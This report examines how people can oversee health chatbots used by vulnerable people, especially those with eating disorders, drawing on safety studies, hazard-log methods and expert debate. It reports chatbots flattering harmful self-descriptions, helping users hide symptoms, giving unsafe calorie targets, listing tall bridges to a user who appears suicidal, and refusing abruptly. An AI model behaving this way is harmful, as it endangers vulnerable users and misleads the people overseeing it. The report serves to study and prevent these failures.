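# Human oversight of chatbots that give health advice to vulnerable people

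## What goes wrong when a chatbot advises a vulnerable person

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in everyday language. People ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines, low moods and diets, and an ordinary answer can seriously harm some of them. Human oversight of a health chatbot means that people watch what it tells users and can correct it, stop it or take over from it.

Human oversight is most needed when the user is vulnerable, meaning that their condition, age or situation makes a wrong or badly framed answer more likely to harm them, or makes them less able to reject it. Teenagers and people in a suicidal crisis may be vulnerable in this way. People with eating disorders are an especially clear example, because the advice that harms them is often advice a doctor would give to someone else.

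### Why ordinary diet advice can feed an eating disorder

An eating disorder is a mental illness in which disturbed eating damages a person's health. It usually also affects how they think about food, weight and their body. People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat and fear gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to compensate, for instance by vomiting or fasting, while people with binge eating disorder binge without compensating. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) counts these illnesses among the deadliest mental health conditions. A person in a larger body can restrict food just as severely as a thin person. Clinicians call this atypical anorexia, and doctors often overlook it.

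*From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how chatbots can affect people with eating disorders. Winecoff works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, and Klyman at Stanford University. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates and sorted the interviewees' concerns into seven types of risk. Some involve plainly harmful behaviour, such as encouraging purging, helping a user hide symptoms from parents, or producing "thinspiration", pictures and text that glorify extreme thinness. The Verge reported in November 2025 that researchers from the same two institutions had already warned that public chatbots did such things (*AI chatbots are helping hide eating disorders and making deepfake 'thinspiration'*).

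General advice on diet and health is harder for a safety filter to catch than a request to hide vomiting, because nothing in it looks wrong. Cheri Levinson, one of the experts, explained that people with eating disorders often think in black and white, which makes it hard for them to weigh advice that sounds authoritative. Another said that people with anorexia may take information about a "normal" diet as a set of rules. A calorie deficit, which means eating less energy than the body uses, then becomes a strict limit instead of a rough guide, and a list of "healthy" snacks can become a list of the only foods allowed. Patients also often lower their target weight as they lose weight, so a target is not a reliable stopping point.

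Brittany Matheson, a clinical psychologist at Stanford, gave the example of a donut, which may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest available choice for someone with anorexia. Adding a disclaimer to the advice may not help because, as Winecoff and Klyman note, people with eating disorders may not read the disclaimer as its writer intended.

This evidence is expert judgement. Winecoff and Klyman did not measure how often chatbots give such advice or how much harm follows, and their experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever helps more than it hurts. But clinicians know the mechanism they describe from treating patients, and it can operate even when the chatbot gets every fact right.

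### Kinds of chatbot

A scripted, or rule-based, chatbot can only send replies that people wrote in advance. In a generative chatbot, a language model (software trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing) composes each reply anew. This matters for oversight because a clinician can read every sentence a scripted chatbot could send before anyone uses it, which is impossible with a generative one. A chatbot's label can be misleading. Researchers described Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, as rule-based, but Sharp and colleagues point out that it also contained an AI algorithm.

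Chatbots also differ in their intended use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, which people use for any subject, including health. Purpose-built chatbots have a stated health use, such as KIT, a scripted chatbot about body image for young people and their parents. The organisation that offers a chatbot to users is its deployer, which may not have built it. For example, a charity might hire a chatbot from a software firm that pays another company for the language model.

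The deployer of a purpose-built chatbot can limit its subject matter and arrange for someone to read the conversations, but no clinic or charity is involved when a person asks ChatGPT about dieting. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and noted that much of the observed harm, including the severe cases, arose when people used general-purpose chatbots on their own initiative and without clinical oversight.

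### Four ways harm arises

**Chatbots mostly answer without first asking about the user.** Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked Meta's Llama how to lose weight in ten days. It suggested eating 500 to 750 calories a day below the amount that keeps weight steady. The study's physicians objected that a cut of 750 can be unsafe, especially for women and children, for whom it may be a larger share of what they need. A doctor would have asked about age, weight and history before answering, and the lack of such questions was the most common fault the physicians found. Giving a chatbot these facts does not always fix the problem. In a Turkish study described in CNA's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?*, researchers asked five chatbots for meal plans for fictional 15-year-olds with overweight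 or obesity. The plans had about 700 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's.

**The chatbot agrees with the user.** Researchers call this sycophancy. It comes partly from training methods that reward a model for replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement. A person with depression or an eating disorder may be looking for confirmation of the belief that makes them ill. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, had seen a simple version of this in a scripted chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves. In its early design, it praised any answer, and some users replied that they appreciated the visibility of their bones. Her team found the problem because clinicians were reading the conversations. Generative chatbots can go wrong in more ways because they can adopt whatever framing the user brings. Duke Today's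 *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026) describes a collection of 11,000 health conversations in which people ask emotional and leading questions, very different from the exam questions used to test these models.

**Risk builds over many turns while each reply looks acceptable.** Shelley Wood, a dietitian in California, told CNA about a patient with bloating and stomach pain who, after many conversations with ChatGPT, ate only papaya, spinach, chicken and eggs for months. The patient lost weight and hair and became fatigued. A reviewer who read a single reply suggesting leaving out one food for a while would probably have passed it. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that most safety tests have the same flaw, because they grade a single reply or the last one in a short script, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over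 days or weeks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

**The chatbot misses or underrates an emergency.** In one test that Morrin reproduces, a user mentions losing their job and then asks for bridges taller than 25 metres. OpenAI's GPT-5, instructed to act as a therapist, replied with a list of tall bridges. Neither remark contains an alarming word, but the combination signals danger. Across the literature, Diel and colleagues found that chatbots typically give adequate safety information when a user asks about suicide, but may overestimate or underestimate severe cases compared with professionals. Similar failures occur with physical illness. In a test of chatbots on diabetic eye disease, *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education* traces most of the potentially unsafe answers to vague or missing advice to seek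 care rather than to invented facts.

### How many people ask, and how often the answer is unsafe

People now commonly ask chatbots for health advice. In a survey of more than 5,500 American adults published in April 2026, which CNA cites, one in four had recently used a chatbot for health guidance. In another, published in January, a third of 1,000 adults said they had used an AI tool to make a nutrition or weight-loss plan, the kind of request that worries eating-disorder clinicians. For mental health, Diel and colleagues report surveys that put the share of users between 24% and 48.7%. They also cite OpenAI's estimate, which nobody outside the company has verified, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions.

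It is harder to say how often these people get a dangerous answer. Draelos and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to find out. They asked four chatbots 222 questions of the kind that patients type into search engines, covering general medicine, women's health and children's health. They entered the questions on the chatbots' public websites, with no added instructions, and collected 888 answers. Fifteen physicians, who did not know which chatbot had produced which answer, marked each answer as acceptable or problematic by the standard of a written reply from a board-certified specialist. The physicians then tagged the faults, using "unsafe" when some part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it.

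| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | between Claude's and Llama's rates |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The chatbots often failed on different questions. Only nine of the 222 questions got a problematic answer from all four chatbots, and 80 got an acceptable answer from all four. So a deployer cannot rely on blocking a list of hard questions.

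These numbers are uncertain, partly because only one physician graded each answer and clinicians do not agree closely about safety. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study of health workers' replies to patients in Nigeria, reports agreement between evaluators on safety of 0.44 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The numbers may also be out of date, because Draelos and colleagues collected nearly all the answers between September and December 2024, and all four companies have since released newer models.

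Newer tests suggest that the problem persists, though they differ too much in subject and method to show a trend. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a 2026 test on diabetic nerve pain, found 28 of 300 answers (9.3%) unsafe or potentially unsafe, with rates from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The graders called six of the 28 major (2% of all answers). These six are closer to the serious errors an overseer should worry about most, which are replies, or failures to respond to danger, that could plausibly cause lasting harm to the particular user.

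Chatbots may be weak on nutrition. In February 2025, Nick Tiller, who studies health misinformation at the Lundquist Institute in California, and his colleagues questioned five chatbots. Their raters judged that 72% of the 50 answers on nutrition would be ineffective or harmful if followed, according to CNA. The questions covered topics "known to be prone to misinformation", so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use, and Tiller thinks chatbots probably do better today.

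Grading a chatbot's answers can also make it look more useful than it is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the public medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or other sources of their choice. On their own, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using other sources. Many did not know what to tell the chatbot or could not separate good information from bad in its answers. These participants were a general sample of the public, and people in distress would probably do no better.

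None of these studies counted injuries. Diel and colleagues found that 18 of the 29 articles on mental health support tested chatbots on written cases, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. No one has measured whether bad answers make users worse, or how often. The one survey among the 29 articles suggested that ordinary users rarely encounter harmful content, but this may not hold for vulnerable users, and even a low rate would affect many people across millions of conversations.

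### What an overseer does, and two ways to get it wrong

Oversight takes two broad forms. A human in the loop checks each output, before or soon after it reaches the user, while a human on the loop watches the system as a whole and steps in on selected cases. People on the loop may rely on flags, which are automatic signals that a conversation may need a person's attention, and may also carry out sampled review, which means reading a chosen share of conversations afterwards. Escalation means passing the conversation or the user to a person or an emergency service when the user needs more than the chatbot can give.

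Having a person check every reply relies heavily on that person's attention. Someone who has approved two hundred sensible replies may approve the next without properly reading it. This tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked is called automation bias.

Any overseer, human or automatic, can miss a dangerous conversation or raise a false alarm about a safe one. Suppose that 100 conversations are dangerous and a monitor flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity is 90%, and it misses ten conversations. If it also leaves alone 95 of every 100 safe conversations, its specificity is 95%, and the other five are false alarms. Setting the same monitor to flag conversations more readily will usually reduce the misses and add to the false alarms.

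False alarms can harm vulnerable people. Winecoff and Klyman describe how social media companies that removed eating-disorder material also removed posts that people relied on for recovery. Morrin compares a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue with a therapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult, and cites evidence from crisis lines that a sudden disconnection can interrupt de-escalation. Reviewing harmless conversations also leaves nurses and other staff less time to read the others.

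Human reviewers will still miss some users at risk, however carefully they read. Two users can type nearly the same words in very different states of mind, and Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Adding more reviewers does not remove these limits on what a transcript can show about a person.

A charity, health service or developer that wants to oversee a chatbot therefore has to decide who should monitor it, what they should read, and how much monitoring is enough given the users and the harm that could come to them. The monitor could be a clinician, trained staff, the company that built the system, or some combination. They could read every message, flagged conversations, or a sample afterwards.

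## Defining what the chatbot may do and which errors matter most

How much supervision a chatbot needs depends first on what its deployer allows it to do. Overseers have little to monitor if the chatbot only explains how to get a referral, but if it also suggests meals, they must look out for calorie targets, food rules that tighten from week to week, and users who should be in hospital. The deployer therefore starts by writing a statement of intended use and a list of the ways the chatbot could harm its users.

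To illustrate the steps, suppose that an eating-disorder charity offers a generative chatbot on its website. The chatbot's 2,000 users hold 10,000 conversations a week, so a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would occur about ten times a week.

### Writing down the intended use

The statement should say whom the chatbot is for, whom it is not for, what it may talk about and when it must hand the user over to a person. Each rule also needs a means of applying it. The charity might write:

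| Decision | The charity's rule | How the charity applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Adults worried about their own eating, including people waiting for treatment | Users open an account and state their age |
| People excluded | Under-18s, people at high medical risk, people who use insulin | Questions at sign-up and every month after that; anyone excluded gets the number of a staffed service |
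| Permitted topics | What eating disorders are, how treatment works, how to ask for help, getting through a difficult meal | The chatbot declines other subjects and gives no figures for calories, weight or exercise |
| Escalation | Any mention of suicide or self-harm; fainting, chest pain or vomiting blood | The chatbot shows emergency contacts at once and alerts a person on duty |

The list includes people who use insulin because some people with both diabetes and an eating disorder skip doses to lose weight. Missed doses can cause an emergency within a day or two.

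An exclusion protects people only if somebody checks it. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested ED ESSI, a scripted chatbot that gives people waiting for eating-disorder treatment in Australia a single 30-minute session. They excluded anyone whose doctor had recorded a high medical or psychiatric risk at referral. Yet body mass indices in the chatbot group, calculated from self-reported heights and weights, went as low as 13.2. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual places adults with anorexia in its most severe band below 15. Perhaps someone mistyped a number, or a doctor judged that person stable, but a charity that relied on the referral letter alone could not tell. Risk can also change quickly while a person waits, so the charity repeats its questions every month.

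JEM, the scripted body-image chatbot formerly called KIT, had no such checks, and anyone could use it without logging in. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, evaluated its first six months of public use in each country. Its makers built it to educate, but in 132 of the 230 survey responses, the user gave a possible eating disorder as a reason for using it. A deployer should expect similar users and plan for them.

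A deployer cannot lower the risk by calling the chatbot's advice "information". Burger and Ghosh (2025) argue in *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* that any AI output that could change how a patient eats or exercises is an intervention. By that test, a suggestion about breakfast needs human oversight.

The escalation rule is the hardest to write because it has to name the person who will respond. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chatbot ED ESSI was developed with ten people who had recovered from an eating disorder and seven psychologists. One psychologist accepted that a chatbot might assess risk but asked what it would then do. In the resulting design, the chatbot gives crisis contacts or, in some cases, ends the session, tells the user to go to the nearest emergency department and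 alerts their doctor. The participants also wanted the chatbot to say at the start that it was not a crisis service and to explain who else might receive information from the session. The charity's anonymous users may have no doctor on file, so the charity would have to collect a contact at sign-up or have its own staff respond to alerts.

### How clinical safety practice builds a hazard list

The international standard ISO 14971 gives makers of medical devices a method for this. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to a hazard, and harm is the injury that may follow. In the charity's case, a calorie target is a hazard, a user with anorexia who reads it is in a hazardous situation, and the harm would be that they eat less and become medically unstable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

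The probability has two parts, which guidance in the standard labels P1 and P2. P1 is the chance that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm. For a chatbot:

Expected cases of harm per week = conversations per week × P1 × P2

Suppose one in 500 of the charity's conversations contains a calorie target, or 20 a week. If one in 50 of those leads to lasting harm, the charity should expect about 20 cases a year; if one in 500 does, about two. The charity can estimate P1 by reading conversations, but without studies of actual injuries P2 is largely a guess. P2 is surely higher for people with eating disorders than for the general public, so the same reply can warrant a higher score on this charity's website than on a cookery site.

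ISO 14971 also sets an order for reducing risk. The maker first tries to remove the hazard through design, then adds protective measures, and uses warnings and instructions last. The charity could design its chatbot not to give calorie figures, add a filter to block any it still produces, and finally display a disclaimer. This order suits users with eating disorders well, because a disclaimer may do little to protect them.

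England's National Health Service has its own version of the method for health software. Its DCB0129 standard covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the software. Both rely on a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs the system off before use. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that this officer may run hazard workshops and check the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted. The results go into a hazard log. In the *Clinical Safety Case Report* for an NHS standard on personalised care plans, the log describes each hazard, its possible causes and its likely effect on patients. It also records a first rating, the assumptions behind it, the proposed remedy and a second rating that assumes the remedy is in place.

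The gap between the two ratings is useful for planning oversight. If the charity lowers a rating because "a nurse will review these conversations", its safety case depends on the nurse, and the higher rating applies again when she is on holiday.

An NHS severity scale, for example, scores harm by how serious it is and how many patients it affects. The death of one patient is "major" and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". Severe injury to one patient who should recover in the short term is "considerable", as is severe psychological trauma to one patient. The number of people affected matters a good deal for chatbots because, while a careless therapist can harm only their own patients, one bad instruction in the charity's software could affect all 2,000 users before anyone corrects it.

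The NHS standards predate generative chatbots, with requirements from 2009 and updates from 2018. NHS England calls both standards mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups found they did not adequately address AI. In the review, NHS England asks whether the guidance should extend to AI and whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements. The consultation's closing date was 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. A charity can use the method in the meantime, but the standards contain little about software that writes a new reply each time.

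### Eight hazards for an eating-disorder chatbot

Severity and likelihood show which hazards matter most. The kind of supervision that could catch them depends partly on how quickly harm follows, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person or a filter could detect the problem in the text.

The ratings below are a first guess for the imaginary charity, like one a workshop of clinicians and former patients might produce and then correct. Severity follows the NHS terms for harm to a single user. Likelihood is how often the fault itself would occur (P1) before the charity adds any safeguards. "Often" means more than ten conversations a week, "sometimes" means one to ten, and "rarely" means less than one.

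| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Speed of harm | Reversibility | Visibility in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a calorie or weight target | Considerable | Often | Days to weeks | Partial: the user may keep the number as a rule | High |
| Praises restriction, weight loss or driven exercise | Considerable | Often | Weeks | Partial | Medium: it reads as encouragement |
| Helps the user hide symptoms | Major | Sometimes | Days to weeks | Partial: treatment starts later | High if the request is open, low if it is disguised |
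| Misses signs of medical danger | Major | Sometimes | Hours | May be impossible | Medium: the fault is something left out |
| Misses or mishandles a suicidal statement | Major | Sometimes | Minutes to hours | May be impossible | High if explicit, low if indirect |
| Reassures the user that they do not need treatment | Major | Sometimes | Weeks to months | Usually possible if someone notices early | Low |
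| Helps to build ever stricter food rules over many conversations | Considerable | Sometimes | Weeks to months | Partial | Very low in any single reply |
| Refuses abruptly when the user discloses something painful | Considerable | Often | Immediate | Often possible with a prompt follow-up | High |

Calorie targets are the easiest of these to control, because numbers are easy to find in text and the charity has little reason to let the chatbot give one. Burger and Ghosh cite other researchers' warning that feedback based only on calorie counts can reinforce disordered eating, even if it looks objective.

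Praise is harder to judge because words that harm one user may be harmless to almost everyone else. Burger and Ghosh give the example of frequent exercise, which a general health service might praise as a sign of an active life. In anorexia, it is often a way of compensating for eating, or a compulsion that causes distress when interrupted. A reviewer needs to know who received a message such as "Well done for getting out for a run every day" to judge whether it was appropriate.

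Parents' questions can also involve concealment. In *Development of a generative AI agent for family support*, Hanzawa, Hasei and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot for parents of children with anorexia. One question concerned a child who shut themselves in the bathroom during or after meals. The chatbot mentioned bowel symptoms and told the parent not to force the child to stop. A clinician objected that the parent needed something specific to do. The team's later version addresses the possibility that the child wants to get rid of the food, and suggests that the child use the bathroom before the meal and stay out of it for an hour afterwards.

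Medical danger and suicide deserve their high ratings. Hanzawa and colleagues cite an average death rate of 5.0% across studies of anorexia, and a higher suicide rate among young patients than in the general population. These hazards also need a faster response than the others. A reviewer who reads the conversation the next morning may still be in time to correct a calorie target, but not to help someone who had chest pain the night before.

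The charity does better to rank hazards by severity and likelihood than to score all five columns and multiply the numbers. With multiplication, a slow hazard that nobody can see in a single reply could get a middling score and attract no particular attention. The charity can use the other three columns to check whether its proposed supervision could work. For instance, to catch food rules that tighten over a month, someone has to look at the same user's conversations together, which is impossible if the service keeps no accounts.

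The list also lets the charity decide in advance what counts as a serious error. Helping with concealment, missing a medical danger and mishandling a suicidal statement should always count. Giving a calorie target would count when the user has disclosed restriction or an eating disorder, as most of this charity's users probably have. Without an agreed definition, two reviewers could read the same hundred conversations and report quite different error rates.

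### Would a scripted chatbot need less supervision?

Designers can remove hazards most directly by writing every reply in advance. The people who helped develop ED ESSI strongly supported this approach, and some mentioned Tessa, the chatbot that had given dieting advice to people with eating disorders. ED ESSI leads each user through seven fixed sections, in one direction only. Its replies can contain a calorie target only if someone wrote it into the script.

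ED ESSI also appears to help. In the trial, Sharp and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people on waiting lists to the chatbot or to web pages on the same topics. On a questionnaire that scores eating-disorder symptoms from 0 to 6, the chatbot group's average fell from 4.0 to 3.1 over three months, while the other group's fell from 4.0 to 3.7. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. By then, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 in the other group.

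The result needs some caution because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. About half of each group had also started treatment within a month, so the later scores partly reflect the work of psychologists. The change in depression did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.251), although the paper's summary lists depression among the benefits over the control group. Depression in the chatbot group did improve significantly from its own starting point, but that is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups.

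The trial provides less evidence about safety than about benefit. ED ESSI's risk alert went off for one participant, who told staff they had triggered it by accident. Sharp and colleagues take this as a sign that the system worked, and it does show that an alert reached people who followed it up. But the trial recorded no real emergencies, so it cannot show how many the system would catch. Even if none of the 30 users came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%, by the usual statistical rule for zero events. In the version produced by the co-design work, only the user could open the saved conversation. Clinicians would learn of a problem through the alert or from the patient, and would have no transcript to read if the alert failed.

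JEM had many more users and even less supervision. It recorded 6,862 sessions in Australia in the first half of 2023 and 1,332 in Canada between September 2024 and March 2025. The websites told visitors that no human monitored the chatbot. Software looked for typed phrases such as "I wish I was dead" and replied with crisis lines, and users could also press a button for urgent help. When the software could not match a message to any script, it told the user so and gave the crisis contacts again. This last rule is a good one for any scripted chatbot, since an unmatched message may be urgent.

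In the JEM evaluation, Sharp and colleagues report that they received no notifications of adverse events from users, but they did not assess all safety outcomes. JEM had no user accounts, so they could not follow anyone up, and the 230 survey responses came from people who chose to give feedback. These figures would therefore miss someone who closed the page in despair. Satisfaction among respondents was high, at 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada, but these scores don't measure whether the crisis detection worked. The evaluation doesn't report how often it was triggered or what it missed.

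Scripts determine what the chatbot can say, but software still has to match the user's words to the right script. It can miss an indirect suicidal remark or answer a worrying disclosure with cheerful praise, so someone should still read some of the conversations to find such mismatches. Reviewers don't need to watch for sentences nobody has seen before, provided that the software really is scripted and stays that way.

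Scripts also limit the help on offer. A parent whose child is refusing dinner may not find that problem on a menu. Hanzawa and colleagues built their generative chatbot for this situation. It supports family-based treatment, in which parents take charge of their child's meals until the child recovers enough to eat independently. Several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, work on each question. The software retrieves relevant passages from a library of treatment manuals, family guides and clinicians' answers, and the model must base its reply on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the parent sees the reply, the software checks it for forbidden content, such as weight or calorie targets that no doctor has set, and has it rewritten if necessary. If a parent asks about hospital admission or the situation seems urgent, the chatbot advises contacting the child's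 doctor.

Six clinicians wrote questions of the kind parents ask, often with follow-ups, and judged the 477 replies. They found 437 (91.6%) clinically appropriate. Of the other 40, 32 lacked information the parent needed, five departed from the treatment, and three failed to direct the parent to help. In one of those three, the parent reported that the child had suicidal thoughts, and the reply gave no clear criteria for seeking emergency care.

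Many of the faulty replies sounded kind. When asked whether a parent could wash the dishes while supervising a meal, the chatbot called it a good idea that might help the parent relax. A clinician disagreed, because the parent needs to sit close and watch. Another reply, about a child who refused to eat, suggested "measures to reduce energy intake". Hanzawa and colleagues report finding no reply that encouraged dietary restriction. The original Japanese may have meant saving energy, since one of the suggested measures was to skip club activities. But the clinician who read the reply took it as a proposal to reduce intake, and a tired parent could do the same. Even with a library of approved texts, a model can add friendly advice that contradicts them.

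The 91.6% figure is probably too high. Each clinician judged only the replies to their own questions, some of them knew what the system was meant to do, and no second person rated the same reply. The three missed escalations make up 0.6% of all replies, but most of the 477 questions probably needed no escalation, and the paper does not report how many did. The chatbot missed 30% of the necessary escalations if there were ten, or 3% if there were 100. The team has since added more sensitive triggers for suicidal thoughts and automatic emergency contacts, but has tried the new version on only a few examples.

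No family had used the chatbot at the time of the study, so its supervision in daily use remains untested. The published design relies on parents to call the doctor when the chatbot advises it, and does not mention anyone who would read the conversations and notice if a parent had not called. The team also did not examine whether the advice got worse as conversations grew longer.

The three projects do not allow a direct comparison of safety because ED ESSI's users were patients screened by doctors, JEM's were anonymous visitors, and the parents' chatbot was used only by clinicians typing invented questions. Still, the case for scripts is strongest where the right response is known in advance and a mistake could be fatal. In the JEM evaluation, Sharp and colleagues suggest combining scripted safety rules with some generated conversation, and the imaginary charity could do this. Its language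 model would explain treatment and help users through difficult meals, while any sign of medical danger or suicide would switch the conversation to fixed wording and alert a person. Above all, the charity would need to test this switch with both indirect and obvious remarks, because a conversation that fails to trigger it stays with the language model.

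## Choosing who oversees the chatbot

When the charity's chatbot raises an alert, it must go to someone who can see what the user wrote, has the authority to act on it, and is on duty at the time. Six groups could do part of this work. The table describes their usual position, which a contract or privacy agreement may change.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can change | How fast they can act | Interest in looking away | Who answers if they fail |
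|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own clinician | Medical history, weight, blood tests; rarely the conversations | The patient's treatment, but not the chatbot | At the next appointment, unless an alert reaches them | Lack of time; fear of blame for anything they have read | The clinician, to a regulator or a court |
| Clinicians employed by the developer | Conversations from many deployers, if contracts and privacy law allow it | Instructions, filters and scripts | Minutes for an alert if they are on shift; days or weeks for a repair | Strong: their employer sells the product | The developer, and the clinician for their own conduct |
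| The deployer's staff | Conversations on their own service and answers given at sign-up | The rules, the opening hours, and whether the chatbot runs at all | Minutes, if on duty | Moderate: funders and the charity's reputation | The charity and its trustees |
| People who have lived with the condition | Whatever the deployer shows them, including meanings that outsiders miss | Wording and rules, if the deployer listens | Weeks, through meetings and reviews | Usually small | The charity that asked for their help |
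| Family | Meals, moods and behaviour at home; rarely the conversations | Support at home; they can call a doctor | Minutes, if they live together | Fear of conflict, or of what they might find | Usually nobody |
| Independent auditors | The records and test results that they obtain | Nothing directly; they can publish or refuse approval | Months | Hope of more work from whoever pays them | The auditing body, under its contract |

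The user's own clinician could oversee the chatbot. Winecoff and Klyman describe how clinicians use a patient's tone, history and body language to judge whether a question about diet reflects a health concern or the illness. But the clinician usually learns about the chatbot only from the patient. In the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, more than three-quarters of psychologists reported that patients were discussing AI in therapy. However, a patient who is hiding symptoms is unlikely to mention a conversation in which a chatbot helped hide them.

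*AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a briefing for a medical informatics policy meeting, describes an invented case in which clinicians recommend a chatbot that they have no means of supervising. The patient, Nico, leaves hospital after treatment for substance misuse, and his care team recommends the chatbot because no continuous outpatient support is available. Over several weeks he tells it things that he no longer tells his therapist or family. When he expresses hopelessness, it replies with motivational phrases and alerts nobody. When his family raises concerns, the team cannot see what he wrote or how the chatbot replied.

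The developer's clinicians have better access and can get the software fixed, but they work for the company that sells it. Auditors depend less on the product's success, but they arrive too late to help anyone in a crisis.

People who have recovered from an eating disorder can recognise language that a clinician might not know, such as "UGW", which means "ultimate goal weight" on pro-anorexia forums. Winecoff and Klyman also describe how Instagram users changed the spelling of banned hashtags so that others could still find them. But reading such material could harm these reviewers. In research that Winecoff and Klyman cite, repeated weight-loss advertisements revived unhealthy fixations in some people who had been getting better. The charity should offer these reviewers support, let them stop at any time, and not make them responsible for night-time alerts.

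Relatives can notice a skipped dinner that doesn't appear in a chat transcript, and their concern is often the first step towards treatment. For the same reason, a user may try hard to hide the problem from them.

### Must a clinician always be involved?

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* presents the dispute over oversight as one about what kind of product a chatbot is. If it is a therapy, a licensed clinician would prescribe it, monitor whether it works and manage any harm. Without that clinician, it would resemble an "over-the-counter" remedy, which people buy without a prescription and whose makers must be able to justify their claims. Many chatbots are already available this way without formal approval or rigorous testing. If a chatbot is instead a friend or companion, it might need much less oversight, although safety concerns would remain.

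This division is more useful to a regulator than to the charity, because the seller can choose the label and the label does not change the risk to the user.

The Academy asked several experts whether a human must always be in the loop. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, says yes, because nobody has shown that AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. He wants experts from outside the project to assess what happens to patients. Nicholas Jacobson, who led a trial of the generative therapy chatbot Therabot, also says yes for now. His team monitored the chatbot during the trial, and he thinks no generative system is ready to treat diagnosed mental illness on its own. He uses "in the loop" loosely, to cover different forms of supervision.

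Hank Greely, a law professor, would put the burden of proof on the people promoting AI. If they can show that a chatbot does at least as well without human involvement, he would no longer require that involvement in direct use. Robert Levenson, a psychologist, warns that people give too much weight to vivid failures. He wants to compare how often terrible events occur with chatbots and with human therapists, who get tired and lose concentration. Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, would decide task by task. He would let software book appointments or give standard advice on sleep, but keep substantial human oversight of diagnosis.

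These experts disagree less about today's chatbots than about whether evidence could ever end the need for a human overseer in future ones. Greely and Jacobson would both require a human until the evidence improves, which for an eating-disorder chatbot comes close to Kleinman's answer. Barron's approach is the most useful to the charity at present because the charity's chatbot does several jobs. Explaining how a referral works needs little clinical attention, but helping someone through a difficult meal needs much more.

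Professional bodies mostly want more clinical involvement. In April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups on AI and digital health. According to TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots*, the AMA asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. It also asked for oversight that matches the level of risk, continuing checks on safety and performance, and chatbots that can recognise high-risk behaviour and refer users to help. These proposals would severely restrict the over-the-counter option, but they wouldn't necessarily put a clinician in every conversation. Much would depend on what counts as treatment, and a regulator might well decide that it includes coaching someone with bulimia through dinner.

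The American Psychological Association has published a guide for the public on using AI safely for mental health information. Such advice relies on users to protect themselves, which is hard for someone whose illness affects their judgement about food. However, in the Academy's report, Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, lists the association among the bodies calling for more clinical oversight and a human in the loop.

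The British Psychological Society surveyed 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports that 88% raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight and 87% worried about inaccurate information. *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving ‘harmful’ mental health advice* (Clarke) quotes one respondent who called for "accountability" from companies that now have few legal responsibilities. BACP, a professional body for British counsellors and psychotherapists, found similar opinions in its own survey, in which 68% of therapists named inadequate regulation and oversight as a main concern and 66% named lack of accountability.

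The surveys show that practitioners are worried, but not that adding a clinician prevents harm. Therapists mainly meet chatbot users who have also sought therapy, and these users may not be typical. Therapists also have a professional interest in concluding that people need therapists. They may still be right, but these limitations are a reason to ask exactly what the clinician would do.

### The problem of waiting lists

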